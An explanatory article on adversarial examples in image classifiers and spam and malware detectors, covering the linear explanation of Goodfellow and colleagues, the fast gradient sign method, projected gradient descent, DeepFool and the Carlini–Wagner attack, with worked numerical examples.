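# Adversarial examples and the linear explanation: how small input changes reveal weaknesses in neural networks

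## What adversarial examples are and how they were found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, without changing its true label, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, the input is a photograph and the change is too faint for a person to notice. A neural network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness. Researchers search for such changes, a practice known as perturbation analysis, because these changes reveal faults that accuracy on ordinary test data does not.

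Why neural networks have this weakness is still an open question. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the most influential answer, attributing the weakness to the nearly linear way networks respond to inputs with many dimensions. Four rival explanations have been proposed since. Comparing them requires a few terms and some history.

### A classifier and its input gradient

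A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. One example is a neural network that tells handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale digits. Its input x is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel, and can be pictured as a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The network passes these numbers through several layers of arithmetic, governed by adjustable numbers called weights, to compute a score for each class. It returns the class with the higher score. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the answer changes from one class to another.

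A formula called softmax turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1. The confidence in a class is e raised to that class's score, divided by the sum of e raised to each class's score. If an image of a 3 gets a score of 2 for "3" and 0 for "7", the confidence in "3" is about 88%. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network has done on this image. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the confidence in the true class, here 0.13. If the scores changed so that "7" led by 1, the confidence in "3" would drop to 27% and the loss would rise to 1.31.

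Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image's pixels to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the input gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each input value changes. If the entry for one pixel is 0.5, then raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.005. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, computes all 784 entries in one backward pass, so anyone who has the weights can quickly find out which pixels to lighten and which to darken.

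### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

The change added to the input is the perturbation, written δ, and the altered input is x + δ. Formal definitions of success differ a little. With f for the classifier and c for the true label, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out three conditions in use:

- f(x + δ) ≠ f(x): the prediction changes.
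- f(x + δ) ≠ c(x + δ): the prediction is wrong for the altered input.
- f(x + δ) ≠ c(x): the prediction differs from the true label of the original.

All three conditions are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and δ is too small to change the true label. They differ in theorems about perfect classifiers, which by definition never satisfy the middle condition.

Calling a perturbation "small" also requires a way to measure its size. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed, and most work measures size in one of two ways. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any one input value. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the straight-line length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The choice affects which perturbations count as small, because the two norms can rank them in opposite orders. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit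 by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8, while changing a single pixel from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the max norm because of how digital images are stored. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards brightness differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called this choice reasonable but arbitrary, because changing one corner pixel by ε and changing the entire image by ε have the same max norm but look different to a person. Both norms are rough stand-ins for human perception.

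An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance, such as "7". Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, from gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, and black-box attacks, which rely on sending queries and reading the answers. They add that even a "zero knowledge" attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking an image classifier, for example, at least knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what kind of pictures it was trained on.

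An attacker who has the model's weights can follow the input gradient, either in one step (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or in many small ones (projected gradient descent, PGD). Without the weights, an attacker usually trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks the substitute, and tries the result on the real target. This works because a perturbation made for one model often succeeds against another, a property called transfer.

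The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs perturbed to fool its current weights. Defences are usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a set limit on perturbation size. If a model classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly and the attack then flips 60 of those, its robust accuracy is 35%. Testing with a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust, and only certification, a proof that no perturbation within the limit succeeds, rules this out.

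Biggio and Roli also object to the common idea that an adversarial example should be the smallest perturbation that works. The smallest perturbation shows how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker who could change the input more would use the largest perturbation allowed and aim for a confident error. They therefore recommend plotting accuracy as the maximum allowed perturbation grows, since a model that is more accurate on clean data may lose accuracy faster.

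### Spam filters and malware detectors

Biggio and Roli date the field's beginnings to 2004, before it became widely known, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer in *Adversarial Classification*. Their filter was naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight based on how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer knew those weights and could add up to 20 words to a message without changing the sales pitch. In a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the words were added and all 481 afterward. A filter that accounted for the spammer's best strategy missed 93, but it was built with exact information about what the spammer could do and at what cost.

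*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the unrealistic assumption that the attacker knows the filter's weights. Its spammer could only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocked. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and used an algorithm to swap words in and out. Knowing only whether each message was blocked was usually enough to defeat the filters, although the attack found no usable starting point in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. When it did find one, it needed a median of 10 to 34 word changes, depending on the filter and the word list. The attack was slow, with medians between 9,000 and 261,000 queries.

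Both studies attacked linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Many in the field hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and found that only 0.025% of the files in their most aggressive attack evaded it, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinearity. But the attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence that the detector would resist a better attack.

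A better attack appeared the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which was first released in 2013. It used the gradient of the classifier's score to change an input so that the score fell, within a limit on the total change. The attack altered a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier labelled it "7", though the image only weakly resembled a 7. The paper also tested the attack on PDF malware detectors that counted keywords in each file. Because removing content tends to break a PDF, the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions nearly always got a malicious file past a linear detector, and the attack also evaded the nonlinear detectors. An attacker who trained a substitute on just 100 files, labelled by querying the target, did almost as well as one with full knowledge of the target.

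Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade in these tests because their scores were almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the altered file towards known legitimate ones, the search could progress and the apparent robustness largely disappeared.

### The discovery in deep networks

The finding that made adversarial examples famous came from researchers who, according to Biggio and Roli, were trying to understand what deep networks (those with many layers) had learned, rather than studying security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to another class. They expected a meaningful change, such as a new background or an altered shape, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

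Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set this up as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the image x′ closest to x that the network labels l, with every pixel kept in the valid range from 0 to 1. That problem is hard to solve directly. They solved an easier one, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) writes as

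minimise c · ‖x − x′‖₂² + loss(x′, l), with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1.

The first term penalises distance from the original, and the second penalises any answer other than l. The constant c sets the balance between them. A large c keeps x′ close to x but may leave the label unchanged, while a small c changes the label but may move the image further than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore ran the search with different values of c and kept the nearest image that got the label l. For each run they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and keeps each variable within upper and lower limits.

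The search worked on every network tested, from small MNIST classifiers to AlexNet, a large network trained on ImageNet's photographs. On ImageNet, a person could not tell the altered images from the originals. A shallow softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final step, was also vulnerable, so the weakness does not require depth.

More surprisingly, the perturbations transferred between models, so networks with different numbers of layers and units often misclassified images perturbed for one another. Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations made for a network trained on one half still raised the error of a network trained on the other, though they fooled it far less often than the network they were made for. This suggests that separately trained models share some of the cause, and it rules out explaining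 each perturbation as an accident of one training run.

### Why random noise does so little

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations caused far more errors than random noise of the same size. Perturbations made for a given MNIST network produced an error rate of 100% on it, while Gaussian noise left the error at about 2%.

Geometry explains most of the gap between random and adversarial perturbations. Near a given image, the decision boundary can be pictured as a flat wall, and only the part of a perturbation that points at the wall moves the image closer to it. In n dimensions, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/√n of its length in any one chosen direction. That is one part in 28 for a 784-pixel digit and about one part in 390 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 input values. Half the time, the perturbation points away from the wall. Goodfellow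 and colleagues make the same point algebraically. The expected product of zero-mean noise with any fixed vector is zero, so the effects of the noise on different pixels mostly cancel. An image can therefore be very close to a boundary and still be classified the same way after almost any random disturbance, so testing with random noise is a poor way to find this weakness.

### The puzzle

Good accuracy on test data suggests that a network separates the classes well, but adversarial perturbations show that nearly every image seems to lie very close to another class. Tanay and Griffin named this conflict the "adversarial examples paradox".

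Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies close to virtually every test image. Tanay and Griffin built a toy classifier to show that this idea is at least coherent. It sorts real numbers into positive and negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier scores perfectly on a random test set. But rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number, so the classifier makes errors arbitrarily close to every test case.

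The analogy shows that a network can be highly accurate and still make errors on nearby inputs. As Tanay and Griffin pointed out, it does not explain why training would produce such an odd result. Szegedy and colleagues only suggested that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks made it possible. The analogy also cannot be literally true of an ordinary network. The scores are continuous functions of the input, so any image where the correct class has a clear lead is surrounded by a region, perhaps a tiny one, that contains no errors. An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for why that region is so much smaller than the changes a person would overlook.

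The cause of adversarial examples was still unsettled in 2026, when Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether the weakness comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry and the data or from the design of the networks. There are five competing explanations. The linear explanation is that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so many tiny changes that push the output the same way add up to a large change. Tanay and Griffin's boundary explanation is that the decision boundary separates the classes correctly within the data manifold, the thin part of input space where natural inputs lie, but is so close to the manifold that a short step off it crosses the boundary. According to the high-dimension explanations, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces puts most points of a widely spread class near the edge of its region under almost any classifier. The feature explanation is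 that models rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on natural data but that a small perturbation can reverse. The superposition explanation is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and a perturbation can disturb one feature through the others.

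## The linear explanation: many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, and a linear model with enough inputs is easy to fool. In 2014, other researchers had attributed the problem to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by relying on a single model instead of averaging several, or by too little regularisation (techniques that keep a model from fitting accidents of its training data). The argument from linearity takes a few lines of algebra for a linear model, but extending it to deep networks requires a hypothesis and some experiments.

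### The arithmetic of a linear score

The argument starts from the limited precision of inputs. If a perturbation changes each pixel value by too little for an 8-bit image to record, a sensible classifier should give the original and altered images the same label, at least when the classes are well separated.

A linear classifier can fail this test. Its score is a weighted sum:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

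Some linear classifiers also add a constant, which no perturbation affects. With a perturbation δ, the score becomes

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

The term w·x is the old score, so the whole effect of the perturbation is w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. An attacker who wants to raise the score can choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. If wᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if wᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way, the product is ε times the size of the weight. The best perturbation is therefore

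δ = ε·sign(w)

where sign(w) replaces each positive weight with +1 and each negative weight with −1. (Goodfellow and colleagues leave the ε out of this formula, and Tanay and Griffin restore it.) If m is the average size of a weight, the score rises by ε·m·n. Reversing every sign lowers it by the same amount.

The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

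Take a 224 by 224 colour photograph, with n = 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.007. Changing one value by ε moves the score by only 0.007 × 0.01 = 0.00007. But all 150,528 changes move the score in the same direction, so together they move it by about 10.5. Suppose the classifier converts its score to a confidence with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 5 gives 99.3% confidence in the correct class. Subtracting 10.5 lowers the score to −5.5 and the confidence to 0.4%.

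If random noise moves each value up or down by 0.007, the effects on the score mostly cancel out. Their sum grows only with the square root of n, so the score typically moves by 0.00007 × √150,528, or about 0.03, and the confidence stays at 99.3%. Both perturbations have the same max norm and Euclidean norm, and differ only in the arrangement of plus and minus signs.

With the same weights and the same ε, the worst perturbation of a 784-pixel digit would shift the score by only about 0.05. This comparison assumes that ordinary scores stay the same size as n grows, which may not be true of real classifiers.

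Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in an innocent-looking picture. If the photograph's values are typically around 0.5, its Euclidean length is about 194, while the perturbation's is 2.7. Yet the photograph adds 5 to the score and the perturbation subtracts 10.5. This happens because a linear score depends only on the part of each that lies along the weights, and the perturbation lines up with the weights exactly, while the photograph does so only loosely.

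### Linear classifiers in practice

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, a linear classifier that uses the logistic function above. They trained it to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and it had an error rate of 1.6%. Perturbing the images with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. Because the perturbation depends only on the weights and the true label, the same pattern is added to every 3 and subtracted from every 7. A person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between the two digits.

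Earlier measurements by Szegedy and colleagues are also evidence against extreme nonlinearity as the cause. They measured the distortion (root-mean-square change per pixel) their attack needed to reduce a model's accuracy on MNIST training images to zero. The average was 0.062 for a linear softmax classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers each. If extreme nonlinearity were the cause, the linear classifier should have been much harder to fool. Linear classifiers trained with a stronger penalty on large weights needed more distortion, up to 0.14, but the one that needed 0.14 misclassified 20% of ordinary test images.

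### Why deep networks are nearly linear

A deep network cannot be entirely linear, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks are still "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", and that this results from how people design them. Training sends gradients backward through the layers, and each unit multiplies the gradient by the slope of its response. Where the response is flat, the slope is close to zero and almost no gradient reaches the layers below. Designers therefore prefer units whose responses contain long straight stretches.

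The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the most common example. It outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) explained in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that a given image switches some units on and leaves the others at zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network's output before the final softmax is exactly a linear function of the image. A large enough change to the image switches some units on or off, and a different linear function then applies. Gradients flow well along the active paths, which makes training easier. When trained only on labelled images, their ReLU networks made fewer errors than networks with S-shaped tanh units on all four image collections they tried. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, the error rates were 16.4% for ReLU and 19.3% for tanh.

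Maxout units, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in most of their experiments, output the largest of several linear functions. In *Maxout Networks*, Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013) described them as "locally linear almost everywhere" and argued that dropout, a common training technique, enlarges the linear regions around training images. Dropout disables a random selection of units at each training step, so each unit learns to give roughly the same output whichever of its inputs are missing. As a result, it seldom switches from one linear function to another.

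Two other designs have the same tendency. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process sequences, store information in a linear unit that feeds its value back to itself with a fixed weight. Sigmoid units have an S-shaped response that is nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. Practitioners tune sigmoid networks carefully to keep most units in the nearly straight part.

### The fast gradient sign method

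If a network is nearly linear around an image, an attacker can treat it as a linear model. Let J(x) be the loss on image x, with the weights and the true label held fixed, and let g be the input gradient. For a small perturbation,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ

This has the same form as the linear score, with g in place of w, so it has the same solution. The perturbation that raises the approximate loss most, within a max norm of ε, is

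δ = ε·sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes g in one backward pass, whereas the optimisation used by Szegedy and colleagues needed many passes per image. The predicted increase in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the 150,528-value photograph with ε = 0.007, if those absolute values averaged only 0.001, the loss would rise by about 1.05, which would cut the confidence in the true class to about a third of its former value.

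For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. If the true label y is written as +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−y·score)), which falls as y·score rises. The perturbation that raises the loss most is therefore the one that lowers y·score most, −y·ε·sign(w). The input gradient is −y·w times a positive number, so FGSM returns this perturbation. The loss is a curved function of the score, but the curvature affects only how much the loss rises, not which perturbation is worst.

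That guarantee doesn't hold for more complicated models. With more than two classes, a single perturbation usually can't line up with every class's weights at once. With hidden layers, the gradient also changes as the image changes, so the best direction at the start may not be the best a short distance away. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether one straight step is enough to fool a deep network.

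### Attacks on ImageNet, MNIST and CIFAR-10

The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues started with a photograph that the network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.007, the network labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the perturbation pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. When GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers, the smallest step in an 8-bit image corresponds to 0.007, so the argument from limited precision applies directly.

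The panda is only one picture, and the network was not very sure of it to begin with. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues later found that FGSM gave an error rate of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for ε between 2 and 32, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The attack therefore works on many photographs, but the error rate barely changed as ε grew, which suggests a limit to the linear approximation. In a linear model, a sixteenfold increase in ε would move the scores sixteen times as far and should have pushed the error rate much higher.

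Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates on two smaller collections. On the MNIST test set with ε = 0.25, a shallow, linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deep maxout network, which got fewer than 1% of ordinary digits wrong, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed ones, with a higher average confidence of 97.6%.

The other collection was CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 colour images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A convolutional maxout network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, misclassified 87.15% of the images perturbed with ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

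The MNIST tests need a different justification from the panda example because people can see the changes. A change of 0.25 is about 64 steps on an 8-bit scale, far more than rounding would remove. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should still tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, because MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink" and people can easily read the altered digits. The errors are therefore real failures, but they show less about imperceptible changes than the ImageNet results do.

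Goodfellow and colleagues also tested another simple method that, like FGSM, needs little computation. They treated an image as an arrow in input space and rotated the arrow slightly towards the gradient, which reliably produced errors. They took the success of such simple methods as evidence for the linear explanation.

### Continuous ranges instead of scattered pockets

Under the linear explanation, an image that is changed further and further in a harmful direction should cross into the wrong class and stay there. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested instead that adversarial examples are scattered like the rational numbers. In that case, a wrong answer would occur only at very precise points, and changing the image slightly more would usually restore the right one.

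Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image of a 4 along the FGSM direction, varying ε from negative to positive values, and plotted the maxout network's ten class scores. The scores formed visibly straight segments and became extreme as ε grew large. The network misclassified the image across wide, unbroken ranges of ε and classified it correctly only in a narrow range around the original image.

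The plot shows only one line through one image, but it fits the high success rate of FGSM, which would rarely succeed in one step if errors were isolated points. The exact perturbation therefore matters little, since any direction that points partly along the gradient will cause an error if ε is large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why one perturbation can work on many images, and why a perturbation often transfers to another model that has learned similar weights.

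### Model averaging and generative training

Averaging several networks did little to protect against adversarial examples in an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. This was evidence against the idea that each network has its own odd errors, which would cancel out in an average. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST, using different random seeds for the starting weights, the order of the data and the units that dropout disabled. When they attacked the average of all twelve with ε = 0.25, the error rate was 91.1%, no better than the 89.4% for a single network. The combined model still misclassified 87.9% of the images when they computed the perturbation from only one of the twelve.

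The 87.9% figure is the more informative of the two because that attack used no information about the other eleven networks. If the errors came from accidents of individual training runs, eleven correct answers should have outweighed one wrong one. But all twelve networks had the same architecture and training data, so the experiment does not rule out either as a cause.

A different proposal was that classifiers are vulnerable because they learn only to separate the classes. A generative model, which learns what the inputs look like, might tell real digits from altered ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model that can also classify. Its error rate was 0.88% on ordinary MNIST digits and 97.5% on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. They could compute gradients through the whole model, so they knew they were attacking the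 generative model itself rather than a separate classifier placed on top of it. Generative training is therefore not enough by itself, though Goodfellow and colleagues allowed that another form of it might still help.

### Confident answers to random noise

The linear explanation also implies that a classifier can give its most confident answers far from any training example, because a linear score keeps growing as an input moves further in the direction of the weights. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to classifiers trained on MNIST. Since noise is not a digit, they counted any answer with more than 50% confidence as an error.

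A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Its softmax layer forces the ten confidences to add up to 1, but the network could have spread them evenly. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that layer with ten independent outputs, which could all be low, the error rate was still 68%. A linear softmax classifier had an error rate of 59.8%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network gave confident answers to 93.4% of 1,000 noise samples.

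The wrong answers were concentrated in a few classes. The MNIST network labelled 45.3% of the samples it got wrong as 5s and none as 8s, and the CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of its errors as frogs. Changing a noise sample by one gradient step towards a chosen class was often enough to make the network assign it to that class. The average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 75.3%, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had recently made similar "fooling images" with an evolutionary algorithm that ran for tens of thousands of generations.

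These results support the claim that networks behave roughly linearly well beyond their training data. They are weaker evidence about small perturbations. Half the values in the noise are negative, which no MNIST pixel can be, so the noise samples are much further from any digit than an adversarial example is.

### Easy to train, easy to perturb

If linearity causes the weakness, strongly nonlinear models should behave differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which compares the input with a stored central point for each class. Its confidence in a class is high near that point and falls quickly in every direction. The network gave no confident answers to the noise samples.

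The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples", but only in the sense that their confidence is low when they are fooled. The error rate is also hard to interpret because FGSM assumes that the model is nearly linear, so it may be a poor attack on an RBF network, just as attacks designed for linear classifiers were a poor test of nonlinear malware detectors.

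An RBF unit responds only near one point, so it is poor at recognising the same digit written in different ways. A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, which helps it recognise new examples but makes it respond too strongly to unfamiliar ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both in deep networks built from quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. Every version that was nonlinear enough to resist perturbation had a high error rate even on its training data.

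Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that making a network easier to train tends to make it less resistant to attack. The linear responses that let gradients pass through many layers also let small input changes add up. The evidence for a general trade-off is thin, since it consists mainly of failed attempts to train certain models with the methods of 2014. The researchers suggested that better optimisation methods might overcome the trade-off.

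Goodfellow and colleagues also thought that deep networks could resist adversarial examples. A linear model cannot hold its output constant around each training image while giving different outputs to different images. A network with a large enough hidden layer can approximate a function that does both, but ordinary training does not require the network to learn one. When they trained a maxout network on FGSM inputs, its error rate against FGSM dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%, so the architecture alone did not determine how vulnerable the network was.

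### A sufficient cause or the main cause?

The 2014 paper claims that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces "is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". The algebra and the test on 3s and 7s establish this for linear models. For deep networks, the success of FGSM shows that a linear approximation is good enough to find errors. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that the linear nature of networks is the "primary cause" of their vulnerability.

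The experiments do not establish the bold claim. Any smooth function is almost linear over a short enough distance, so a gradient step can succeed against a model that curves sharply elsewhere. The loss must also be steep enough to rise far within ε, which linearity does not guarantee. For example, a linear classifier would resist the attack if ε·m·n were smaller than the correct class's lead. A full explanation therefore also has to cover why training makes networks so sensitive to changes that people ignore. The unbroken ranges of wrong answers do not establish the claim either, because any fairly flat decision boundary has such a range on its far side, whatever the boundary's cause.

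Later tests of the linear assumption have had mixed results. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. But *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) derived predictions about vulnerability from a linear model and found that they also broadly held for a two-layer ReLU network.

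In 2016 Tanay and Griffin, who disagreed with the linear explanation, described it as "currently generally accepted". *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) credited it as the first theory to attribute adversarial examples to excessive linearity, and discussed it alongside theories based on high-dimensional geometry and the data manifold. Some researchers still build on the linear explanation. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which studies how to make data useless for training, treats a larger loss of accuracy under FGSM as a sign that a network is more linear. That measure assumes the 2014 explanation is correct, since a steep loss can also make a network lose accuracy under FGSM.

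## How perturbation analysis finds weaknesses or rules them out

Because deep networks are not exactly linear, a network may survive FGSM's single step and still make errors nearby, so a serious test has to search further. Nearly all such tests follow the same procedure:

1. Choose the set of allowed changes, usually every perturbation within a budget ε.
2. Search that set for the change that does the most harm.
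3. Check that the true label survives the change.
4. Report the share of inputs on which the model fails.

Researchers usually rely on a budget small enough that the label should not change, rather than asking people to relabel the altered images. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard max-norm budgets as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The MNIST budget could not be much larger, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker could turn every pixel of any digit the same mid-grey, and no classifier could tell a 3 from a 7.

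### Projected gradient descent

The most common search is PGD, which repeats the FGSM step on a smaller scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, gₜ is the input gradient at that image, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that returns the image to the allowed set. In practice the attack runs as follows:

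1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every input value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Reset any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and keep every pixel between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then perhaps start again from another random point.

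A two-dimensional example shows why recomputing the gradient matters. Suppose an input has only two values, and let u and v be the changes to them in units of ε, so each can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Suppose also that the correct class leads the only other class by

lead = 5 − 3u − v + 4uv

The model makes an error when the lead is negative. At the original input the lead is 5, and a small increase in either u or v lowers it, so FGSM raises both to 1. There, the last term adds 4, which cancels the other two, and the lead is still 5.

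PGD with a step size of 0.5, starting from the original input, goes like this:

| Step | u | v | Lead | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | raise u, raise v |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | raise u, lower v |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | raise u, lower v |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | raise u, lower v |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | (error found) |

After the first step, the new gradient shows that raising v now helps the correct class. The third step would have taken u to 1.5, so the projection returned it to 1. Errors occupy only about 0.6% of the allowed square, so a test with 100 random points would miss them about half the time.

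PGD can still get stuck at a nearby peak, because it follows the gradient and the loss may have many separate peaks within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images. The peaks it reached were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but they were almost equally high. The loss also levelled off after a small number of steps. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with a much higher loss than PGD does, though they allowed that the search could have missed a few isolated, much higher peaks.

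### The smallest change that works

PGD searches for the most harmful change within a fixed size limit. Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, which gives a distance for each image instead of only whether an attack succeeded.

For a linear classifier, geometry gives that distance exactly. If the sign of f(x) = w·x + b decides the class, the decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. The Euclidean distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights. The shortest perturbation that reaches it is

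r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

In the example from the linear explanation, the photograph has 150,528 values, the weights are ±0.01, and the score is 5. The formula divides the score by the Euclidean length of the weights, 3.88, so the boundary is 1.29 away. That is less than 1% of the photograph's length of about 194. In the max norm, the formula divides by the sum of the absolute weights instead, and the distance is only 0.0033.

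*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended this to networks. The algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, takes the shortest step to the approximate boundary, and repeats from the new image until the label changes. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to the boundary with each rival class and steps toward the nearest one. Because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, the algorithm lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

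On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length. FGSM needed 4.7%, using the smallest ε that fooled 90% of the images. This comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM changes every value by the same amount, which is efficient in the max norm but not in the Euclidean norm. The L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it also minimises Euclidean length. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it needed 3.9% and more than 7 seconds per image, while DeepFool needed 3.0% and 0.22 seconds. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not guarantee that DeepFool's perturbations were the shortest possible.

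DeepFool accepts any wrong label. The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, seeks the shortest perturbation that produces a chosen label t. Its Euclidean version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·max(Z_other − Z_t, −κ)

where Z_t is the score of the target class before softmax and Z_other is the highest score of any other class. The second term shrinks as the target class catches up and stops shrinking once the target leads by κ. Setting κ to zero gives an image just across the boundary, and a larger κ gives a more confident error. The constant c plays the opposite role to the one in the formula of Szegedy and colleagues, since it now multiplies the term for the label. A binary search looks for the smallest c that works.

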